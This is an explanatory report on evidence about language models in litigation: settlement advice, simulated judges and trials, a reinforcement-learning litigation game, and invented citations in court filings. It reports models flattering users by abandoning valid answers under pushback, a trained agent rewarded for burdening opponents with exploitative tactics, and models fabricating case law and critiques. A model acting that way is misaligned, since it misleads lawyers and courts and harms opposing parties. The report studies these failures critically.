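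An insurer with many similar lawsuits could run an experiment to measure the effect of filing a motion. In cases where its lawyers thought the arguments for and against filing were evenly balanced, it could file the motion in a random half and compare the results. The clients would have to agree, and the experiment would not show the effect of filing when the motion is clearly a good or bad idea.

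Without random assignment, researchers can compare the same litigation at different times. *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs* (2025) did this for US mass litigation, in which one federal judge manages many related lawsuits before trial. Some judges hold bellwether trials, which test a few representative cases. The paper found that the bellwether process raised the chance of settlement by about two percentage points a month. The effects of the process on dismissals and on plaintiffs dropping their claims varied with the measure used. Comparing a litigation with itself over time accounts for lasting differences between litigations, such as one being stronger than another, but not for the possibility that judges schedule bellwether trials just when the parties are getting ready to settle.

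Lex Machina promises that its customers can anticipate the results of different legal strategies. Supporting that promise requires this kind of evidence, which a table of win rates by tactic does not provide, no matter how many cases it covers.

### Tests of language models on these decisions

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on settlement decisions in real lawsuits, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model chooses the right motion. The closest evidence covers only parts of the problem or comes from disputes outside court.

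The most impressive result comes from the Wolters Kluwer post, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. The post's author tried the series of prompts on 12 past disputes and reports that each suggested figure was within 10% of the actual settlement. The author had refined the prompts first, and the post doesn't describe a separate set of disputes for testing them. The documents may also have contained earlier offers, which would make the final figure much easier to guess. The author is also building a dispute resolution service on the method. Even an accurate figure would show where parties tend to settle, not whether either of them got a good deal. Forecasts that a case will settle at all don't show this either. *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) produced such forecasts by giving a language model both sides' statements and the five most similar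 past disputes.

Models' advice can also change when the same odds are worded differently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal or consumer rights, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They described the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, and each model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32.4% of comparisons. Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when given the chance of success but advised against acting when given the chance of failure.

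If the company's lawyer asks about a 45% chance of winning, she may get different advice than if she asks about a 55% chance of losing. In a further test on three of the models, stating both probabilities together reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when the researchers repeated an identical question. Telling the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 22.8%. The researchers measured only consistency, so a model that always gave the same bad advice would have received a perfect score.

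More experiments have studied negotiation, though mostly outside litigation. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After a randomly chosen half of the pairs had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted. These pairs adopted the revision 87% of the time and were 0.74 points more satisfied than the control group on a seven-point scale. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

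A similar step could help the sensor company and the competitor, who might add a supply contract or an inspection of the competitor's files to a payment they had already agreed on. But the buyer and seller in the experiment had no history of conflict, and the researchers told them they were not competing with each other for the bonus. Litigants may be much less willing to confide in a shared intermediary, particularly when they fear the other side could use their answers if the deal collapsed. The experiment also didn't test whether a model can bargain well for one side. According to earlier research that Yang and Nyarko review, models negotiating with people tend to concede where a person would hold out, and a persistent opponent can exploit them.

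The participants in Hale and Gratch's (2026) *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* were in a dispute, which makes the study closer to a lawsuit. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. The study found only marginal evidence that the AI mediators also helped the parties find better deals, and it did not compare them with experienced mediators.

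Language models may be poor at judging whether a settlement was good. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) compared legal experts' and models' ratings of simulated mediations for satisfaction, consensus and the risk of later litigation, using 50 cases for each. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.358.

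The evidence on how well AI systems choose procedural steps consists mainly of examples and graders' comments. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, includes a worker who signed a compensation agreement after an injury and now wants to get out of it. The appeal court had revoked the agreement for gross unfairness and held that arguing it was invalid was the wrong route. One model focused on invalidity, procedure and social insurance, misstated the settlement amount and scored zero for resolving the issue. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) report in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* that models regularly passed the multiple-choice parts of Indian legal exams, but graders found that their long answers repeatedly failed to follow procedure. The researchers recommend that people decide on procedure and on what to ask the court for.

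## Rehearsing a case against simulated opponents and judges

Before a hearing, lawyers often practise on colleagues who play the opponent or the judge. A language model can play either part at any hour and at little cost. The simplest way to use one is to ask it to attack the lawyers' own case. Lawyers can also stage a hearing in which models argue each side before a simulated judge, a language model told to decide the case as a court would. The most ambitious systems have software agents play out a lawsuit many times and search for the strategy with the best outcome.

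### Asking a model to attack the case

Gusdorff (2026), a California appellate lawyer who represents plaintiffs, argues in *The cold-eye advantage* that lawyers who have worked on a case for years stop noticing its weak points, and that a model can find them because it has no stake in the team's theory. The article gives her opinion, not the results of a study. She recommends giving the model a short factual summary and a narrow task. The engineer's lawyer might ask it to retell the client's story using only admissible evidence, and to mark every point that rests on an assumption. Before filing a motion, the lawyer could ask for a judge's shortest route to denying it. Gusdorff also thinks models are good at spotting facts that do more damage together than separately, such as a plaintiff's earlier injury, late report and gap in treatment.

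Guttenbeil (2026) complains in *Hallucinated scepticism*, a July opinion article in Australia's Lawyers Weekly, that when he asks models to criticise his strongest documents, they invent weak points "almost every time". The criticism looks rigorous until he challenges it, which he considers a hazard for people who are not experts.

Neither article reports a test, and both experiences are plausible. A model that always finds something to criticize will find real weaknesses in a weak case but invent some in a strong one. Several of Gusdorff's sample prompts ask for a fixed number of problems, such as the three worst facts or the five most damaging questions for a witness, which encourages the model to pad the list. Allowing it to answer "none" may not be enough, since the single agents in Zhang and Ashley's tests rarely abstained even when told to. A team could check the model by giving it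 two versions of a brief, one with a planted error. If it objects just as strongly to the sound version, its objections don't show where the brief is weak.

Gusdorff warns that leading questions turn the model into an echo chamber, and some experimental evidence suggests that a lawyer who disputes a criticism in the same conversation may also talk some models out of a valid point. In one part of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, models decided a legal dispute and then received an argument for the other side. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the argument in a fresh prompt, it reached the opposite result in 11% of trials. When the prompt also contained its earlier answer, with the argument as the user's reply, it switched in 55%. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to switch when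 the prompt included its earlier answer.

### When the better advocate wins

In that study's main experiment, the researchers staged hearings of 15 appeals, using arguments written by the study's four advocate models. The appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, had all divided the real judges. In each hearing, a simulated judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers tested 20 simulated judges, some of which were the same model set to different amounts of reasoning.

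Persuadability measures how far a judge's decision depends on which advocate wrote the arguments rather than on the case. The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so if only the case mattered, each would win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, persuadability is |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, it is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. It is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when the same one always wins.

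Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, in 63% to just over 90% of trials. The table shows six of the judges. Its first column of figures comes from trials where the advocates had only the facts and the legal question.

| Simulated judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when order was reversed | Gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments |
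|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

The facts and the law still mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 disputes, whoever wrote the arguments. Some persuadability is also desirable, because a judge should take the parties' good arguments into account.

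A simulated judge can have a low persuasion figure because it has reached its own assessment of the case or because it cannot distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the hardest judge to persuade in the table, but reversing the order of the two sides changed its decision in 58% of trials. When it received an argument for only one side, it abandoned its earlier answer in about four out of five trials. A team that chose this model because advocates rarely swayed it would be rehearsing before a judge whose decisions were close to random.

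Reversing the order changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of this was a steady bias. In the published table, five judges significantly favoured the side that came second and two favoured the side that came first, although the text counts eight biased judges. The researchers conclude that order matters beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but their figures support this better for some models than for others. A judge that gives its usual answer 97% of the time should disagree with itself in at most 6% of repeated pairs, so Claude's 18% suggests an effect of order. A judge that gives its usual answer 92% of the time could disagree with itself in 8% to 15% of pairs, so inconsistency alone could explain Gemini's 11%.

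The researchers also tried to separate legal content from style. They had two copies of the same model argue against each other, one with the arguments from the real case and the other with only the facts. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, taking 51% to 68% of the trials. Judges were also easier to persuade on US disputes than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably have more knowledge of US law, so this too suggests that they respond to legal content, though few of the differences between countries were statistically significant. Content therefore has some effect, but the study cannot show how much.

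Other preferences are harder to justify. When the two sides made different numbers of points, the side with fewer won 57% of trials judged by one version of Gemini 3 Pro, while the side with more won 59% of those judged by one version of Qwen3-8B. A team that tuned its brief to the Gemini model would cut arguments that would help it with the Qwen model.

To compare the simulated judges with people, the researchers asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, little better than chance. Like the simulated judges, both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The simulated judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did. Two graduates with such low agreement can't stand in for a panel of judges, so we don't yet know how closely the simulated judges' preferences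 match those of a real court.

### The same question and a different verdict

A simulated judge may give different answers to the same arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 cases in which a US federal appeals panel had split over who should win. They had the model o1 write a short summary of each case's facts and both sides' best arguments, with the names changed so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three models who should win each case, repeating the question 20 times in identical words with the settings that should make the answers most repeatable.

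A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These rates are for 2024 models and should not be applied to current ones. But the later models in the table above still varied in their answers when they saw the same facts and no arguments.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no flawed analysis in them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In a dispute over commercial speech, for example, the model found in some runs that a restriction went no further than necessary and in others that it went too far. A lawyer who runs the question once gets a well-reasoned opinion and no sign that the next run could reach the opposite conclusion.

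The models agreed with the real court in 46% to 54% of answers, about the rate expected from guessing. Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases, so a high score was unlikely. The models agreed with each other much more often, in 70% to 79% of answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side in some questions, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. In either case, a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than a legal team may assume.

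These findings matter most to a team that writes several drafts and files the one its simulated judge prefers. Suppose the engineer's lawyer has ten equally good drafts, and the judge's verdict on each is a coin toss. If the lawyer runs each draft 20 times, the highest-scoring draft will win about 67% of its runs on average, although its true rate is 50%. Running that draft again would expose this luck, but not a preference peculiar to the model, such as Gemini's for fewer points, because that preference would appear again in every run. Using judges from different makers and presenting the sides in both orders would help with that, but would not reveal a preference that all the models share and human judges do not.

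### How a simulated judge differs from a human one

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared a model with real judges on the same case. It reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each decided an appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The original researchers varied the defendant's character and the precedent in the file. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. It was persuasive rather than binding, but it was legally relevant, and the defendant's character was not supposed to be.

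Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same case 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 100% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 96% for the unsympathetic one. The published differences imply that the human judges upheld it 40% and 100% of the time. Sympathy had a significant effect on the judges' decisions but precedent did not, and the reverse was true for GPT-4o. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved more like GPT-4o.

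GPT-4o often departed from precedent. It upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent pointed to reversal, perhaps because it tends to side with the lower court. The human results are also uncertain, since each combination had only about eight judges. Judges who saw the sympathetic defendant upheld his conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it was against him, which makes little sense and may be due to the small sample.

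None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Published opinions contain the reasons judges give and may omit what moved them, which could explain why a model trained on legal texts does not reproduce sympathy's influence. If the engineer copied the files because her manager had told her to keep backups at home, a simulated judge might treat that as irrelevant to a point of law, and a lawyer who then cut it from the brief could lose a fact that would have affected a human reader.

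Telling the model to behave more like a human judge did not work well. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, GPT-4o answered 17 or 18 for every version of the case. When told that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it showed no sympathy effect and also stopped responding to the precedent. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, an effect they describe as being in the wrong direction.

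The researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', with GPT-4.1 the exception. Newer models were not generally closer to the judges. GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 60. Posner and Saran leave open whether the judges or the models decided better, but a rehearsing lawyer needs a simulated judge that behaves like the one who will hear the case. This evidence comes from a single war crimes appeal, which is very different from a motion about calibration files.

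### Full trials in simulated Chinese courts

Some systems simulate the whole trial. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which takes a criminal case through five stages, from the opening formalities to the defendant's final statement and the judgment. Language models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and court stenographer. The main participants prepare a strategy, look up statutes and similar cases, and revise the strategy after each stage. For 200 cases, the researchers compared the real sentences with those the models produced with and without the simulated trial.

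| Part of the sentence | Correct without the trial | Correct with the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term within the right legal range | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Whether to grant probation | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| Whether to impose a fine | 68.0% | 83.5% |

The simulated trial barely affected the choice of sentencing range but helped considerably with probation and fines. The average error in the length of the prison term also fell, from 41% of the real term to 35%. The test measured only sentencing, so a civil litigant could not use it to judge how well such a system predicts who wins. Zhang and colleagues also had a model extract the charges and evidence from case documents that contained the real judgment, so information about the judgment may have leaked into the simulation, a risk that some forecasts of case outcomes share.

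Three legal experts then compared transcripts of 20 simulated trials with those of real trials in the same cases, without being told which was which. They preferred the simulated judge in 95% of cases, and the simulated prosecutor and defence lawyer in all of them. But a model's written reasoning tends to read better than a transcript of people speaking, and experts who recognise a model's style are no longer judging blind. The simulation did least well on procedure. On whether the prosecutor's questions were lawful, the experts preferred it in only 40% of cases and called 45% a draw. In one example, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions and the judge allowed them. Such lapses make the system less useful to a lawyer practising objections.

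Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, extended the approach to civil disputes, where the possible remedies are more varied. Their system simulates the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant. On 100 Chinese cases, they compared its judgments with those a model wrote directly from the facts. A model scored both on how closely they matched the real judgment on points such as who was liable and for how much.

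The gains were small. The overall score rose from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek, and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. The clearest improvement was in deciding who was liable. No person checked the scores, and Kimi-K2.5 was also the grader, so it graded its own output in the main comparison.

Further tests on 30 of the cases suggest that such a rehearsal is fragile. Changing the order of the evidence lowered the score from 5.47 to 5.09, a larger change than the trial itself had produced with the same judge. Strengthening the plaintiff's agent raised the score to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff helps the judge see what is being claimed. The scores measure resemblance to the real judgment, so they don't show how often the stronger side won. The simulated judge also received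 the facts that the real court had established, and without them its score fell to 4.95. In the engineer's case, the two sides dispute those facts, and no one can supply them before trial.

### Agents that search for a procedural strategy

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) tackles a harder task, choosing a sequence of moves. The system reduces a lawsuit to a game between a plaintiff and a defendant. On each turn, an agent picks one of 13 actions, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, offering to settle or asking for sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct. A rules engine checks whether the action is available and updates each side's costs and "burden", a number representing the work and pressure it faces. Some events temporarily block certain actions. A bankruptcy filing, for instance, stops motions and document requests.

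The judge in this game is a set of probabilities and reads no arguments. Badhe used two versions. The permissive judge grants 65% of requests and has a low tendency to impose sanctions, while the strict judge grants 35% and has a high tendency to impose them. Researchers can therefore use the game to study timing and cost, but not the quality of arguments.

Four kinds of agent played. One followed fixed rules written by hand. GPT-4o chose moves directly in another. A third learned which general tactic to use, such as delay, and left GPT-4o to pick the move. The fourth, the trained agent, learned by reinforcement learning, in which software repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Apart from a bonus at the end, its reward for each turn was:

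reward = 0.20 × increase in the opponent's burden − 0.01 × increase in its own cost − 0.01 × increase in its own burden

A plaintiff's win earned a bonus of 5 points, the same as adding 25 units to the opponent's burden. Each unit of burden on the opponent added 20 times as many points as a unit of the agent's own cost subtracted. The formula therefore rewarded agents directly for burdening their opponents, although Badhe presents the harmful tactics as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them. The instructions to GPT-4o also contained an example that labelled filing for bankruptcy a good move when the tactic was delay.

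The effective win rate counts a settlement as half a win. The exploit score combines the opponent's costs and burden relative to the agent's own, settlement offers made with a weak case, and a term for avoiding sanctions. Badhe flagged an episode as exploitative if its score reached 0.6. The rating comes from a league in which every agent played every other, and it uses the Bradley–Terry method, which Mojon and colleagues used to rank law firms.

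| Agent | Effective win rate | Episodes flagged | Exploit score as plaintiff | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.742 | 96% | 1.3 | −97.6 |
| Learned tactic, GPT-4o picks the move | 0.571 | 96% | 1.1 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.433 | 100% | 15.8 | 95.9 |
| Fixed rules | 0.254 | 100% | 40.0 | −97.9 |

The trained agent won most often but has almost the same rating as the fixed rules, which won least. It had practised only against the fixed rules, for 300 episodes, and in the league it had an advantage over no other agent. Badhe says the mismatch arises because the rating reflects the whole league and not only wins. A simpler explanation is that the agent learned to beat one predictable opponent. The rating is more relevant than the win rate to a law firm, which would want to know how a strategy does against an opponent who adapts.

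The flags don't separate abuse from ordinary litigation. If both sides have spent the same amount, the cost part of the score is 0.35, and if each has a burden of 10, the next part adds 0.23. An evenly matched lawsuit therefore scores 0.58, and one settlement offer by a side with a middling case would take it past the threshold. A second table in the paper gives lower rates, but they still range from 70% to 100% of episodes.

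High exploit scores are also hard to interpret because their largest component divides the opponent's fees by the agent's own, so an agent that spends almost nothing can get an enormous score without doing anything aggressive. This may be why the fixed rules have the highest score but the fewest wins. Badhe also writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduce exploitation, but the published averages don't fall. The mean score was 24.6 when the judge's tendency to sanction was 0.10 and 25.7 when it was 0.90.

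Badhe acknowledges that the simulation uses no real court data and heavily simplifies the law. It measured how four programs performed under invented costs and probabilities, not whether the winning sequences would work in a real court or whether lawyers or AI systems use them there. It does show how easily someone building a strategy tool could choose a convenient formula that rewards harming the opponent.

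### Moves that the rules allow and the purpose forbids

In a real US lawsuit, a lawyer who followed the trained agent's incentives could face penalties even if every move was available. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a complaint, motion or other paper to the court, including a self-represented litigant, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. They also certify that the paper has no improper purpose, such as to harass, cause unnecessary delay or needlessly increase the cost of the case. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper.

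The kind of pressure the trained agent used most would occur in discovery, where Rule 26(g) applies instead of Rule 11. The person who signs a discovery request certifies that it has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome, given the needs of the case, the amount in dispute and the importance of the issues. If the certification is false without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction. Section 1927 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code also lets a court make lawyers personally pay the extra costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Courts also have an inherent power to punish bad faith. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an order under that power for almost $1 million in legal fees.

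Lawyers also have professional duties that apply whether or not the opponent complains to the judge. Most US states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which forbid frivolous claims and discovery requests and require reasonable efforts to move a case along. Under the official comment on delay, a client has no legitimate interest in benefiting financially from otherwise improper delay, so a lawyer can't justify stalling by pointing to the client's instructions. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows the judge to award the engineer her legal fees if the company brought its trade secret claim in bad faith.

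A gate in a program like LegalSim checks whether a move is possible at that moment. Whether the rules allow the move also depends on why the party makes it and whether the case needs it. Suppose the sensor company requests five years of the engineer's messages, in several rounds, with a settlement offer after each. The federal rules set no fixed number of document requests, so each round would pass the gate. The requests may be legitimate, even if expensive, if the company has reason to think she sent the calibration files to others. But if it expects to find nothing and wants her to run out of money, the same requests violate Rule 26(g). Purpose also matters in bankruptcy, where a filing pauses most lawsuits against the debtor, but a court can dismiss it if it was made in bad faith to gain a tactical advantage.

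The rules also do not forbid every move that costs the opponent money. In the earlier settlement example, the competitor's motion for summary judgment would add to the company's costs, but its purpose was to end the case. A planning tool could reflect this distinction by treating the opponent's costs as a reason for caution instead of a gain. It could also require the lawyer to state why each discovery request is needed, though it would depend on the lawyer to answer truthfully. A tool that instead ranked requests by how much they would cost the engineer would create strong evidence of an improper purpose if the judge saw the ranking.

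## Invented and misread authorities in court filings

Rule 11's duty to base legal arguments on existing law also applies to the authorities a brief cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York held that a fake opinion is not existing law. The case made invented citations famous, but they are the easiest citation errors to catch. Language models also misquote real decisions, cite them for points they do not support, and rely on overruled decisions.

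### From invented cases to overruled ones

A reader can expose an invented case by looking it up. A US citation gives the volume and page where a decision starts, so a made-up one usually leads to a different case or to nothing. A model working from memory can reproduce the format of a citation but combine a plausible name, court, volume and year that don't belong together. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without access to a legal database, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 on supplying or completing a citation. Most models rarely declined to answer. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers, such as a specific but wrong case, more than 94% of the time.

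Retrieval makes invented citations rarer, because the software can link each citation to a stored decision, but it does not eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2024 report that LexisNexis's research assistant had cited cases from 2025.

A false quotation from a real case takes longer to find than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real decision and the reader has to search it for the quoted words. A model predicts the words inside quotation marks like any other text. Retrieval may put the real passage in its prompt, but the model can still reword the passage unless other software checks the quotation against the source. The briefs in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a 2026 appeal, repeatedly quoted a sentence about frivolous claims from an earlier decision. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers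 for Fake Citations* (2026), that decision does not contain the sentence and concerns which local market should set a lawyer's fees, not frivolous claims.

When a filing cites a real case for a point it does not support, the reader has to understand the decision to notice the error. A model without retrieval may have only a loose association between a case's name and its subject. A model that retrieves the text can still misread it, because judges often describe an argument or a lower court's ruling before rejecting it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's assistant cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, the assistant credited a court with recognising users' rights in digital goods they had made in the online game Second Life, when the court had only been describing an announcement by the defendant.

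An overruled decision can pass all of these checks. It exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point, so reading it carefully won't reveal that it was overruled. A model without retrieval may treat the old rule as current law if it learned from decades of text that applied the rule and very little that rejected it. A search tool can make the same mistake, because the old decision may match the wording of the question better than the one that overruled it.

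A citator usually catches this error, but Magesh and colleagues describe one it would have missed. They asked Lexis+ AI when the "undue burden" test applies to abortion laws, and it presented the test as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The answer cited a decision that had described the test but had not itself been overturned, so the citator showed a positive symbol beside it. Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, which left the lawyer nothing to look up. This may have happened because the software withheld citations that its citator had flagged.

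### How often legal research tools make these errors

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could make the same claim if it linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, regardless of relevance. They used a stricter definition, in which an answer is hallucinated if it contains a false statement about the law or cites a source that does not support the answer. Unlike the tests described earlier of faithfulness to supplied facts, this definition also covers the search for sources, so an answer that accurately summarises a case from the wrong jurisdiction still fails.

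The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, disagreements between appeals courts, recent changes in the law and questions built on a false premise. The researchers entered each question by hand between March and May 2024 and graded the answers themselves. Another person, who had not seen the original grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with them on 85%.

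| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

"Incomplete" means that the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing authority. Counting incomplete answers makes Practical Law look better than it was, because it rarely gave a full answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis's were hallucinated, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Practical Law's. All three tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4 without retrieval, but Westlaw's and Practical Law's complete answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

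The tools also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and judged that poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis's 219, and one false statement was enough to fail a whole answer.

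Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the vendors' claims, and say that their figures do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. A journal published the study in 2025, but the answers date from spring 2024. LLRX, a legal research site, notes that the study does not cover two newer tools, LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the current products, so the range of 17% to 33% no longer fairly describes what a lawyer can buy.

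The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score and the quality of cited sources for 40%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

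ChatGPT and the specialised products were both about 80% accurate, but the specialised products scored six points higher on their sources. The average score was 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. A lawyer comparing trade secret law in the Fourth and Ninth Circuits would be asking that kind of question.

These scores do not show how many answers contained a false citation, because an answer can lose points for being vague or incomplete. The test may also overstate how well the industry's tools perform, since companies could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) notes that the market leaders were missing.

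### What the database of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known public record of these errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 1,455 decisions from around the world when he updated it on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

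Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

The list can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court papers lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If 10,000 such papers led to 50 entries one year and 40,000 led to 100 the next, the number of entries would double while the rate halved. The list also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that the parties corrected before a judge wrote about them. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More use of AI, more errors and greater suspicion among judges could all have contributed.

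In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) used the database to examine 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the 129 law firms and government offices behind the filings. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

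Small firms may have less time and fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the US legal profession, so the figures don't establish that their lawyers are more careless. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, and Westlaw's products came second with six. ChatGPT may have been the most widely used tool, so these counts don't show that it is the riskiest.

Self-represented litigants account for more of the US entries than lawyers do. Pfefferkorn found 160 cases involving them in the same download, about 58% of the two groups combined. A year later, Vaquill counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers, which put the self-represented share at about 60%.

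### Six invented decisions in New York

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed authority that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

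Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for case law and for more cases. He worded each request as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT made them up. The company in the sensor dispute could have made the same mistake if it had sued after three years and asked a chatbot for decisions that extended the limit.

Schwartz wrote the brief, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style and read none of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and the judge's own search also failed.

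When the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over a man's death becomes a claim by a passenger who missed his flight. The docket number belonged to another case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that the opinion was not genuine. The opinion contained three of the four kinds of error: it cited further cases that did not exist, attributed a false quotation to a real Supreme Court decision, and relied on several real decisions that had nothing to do with the point.

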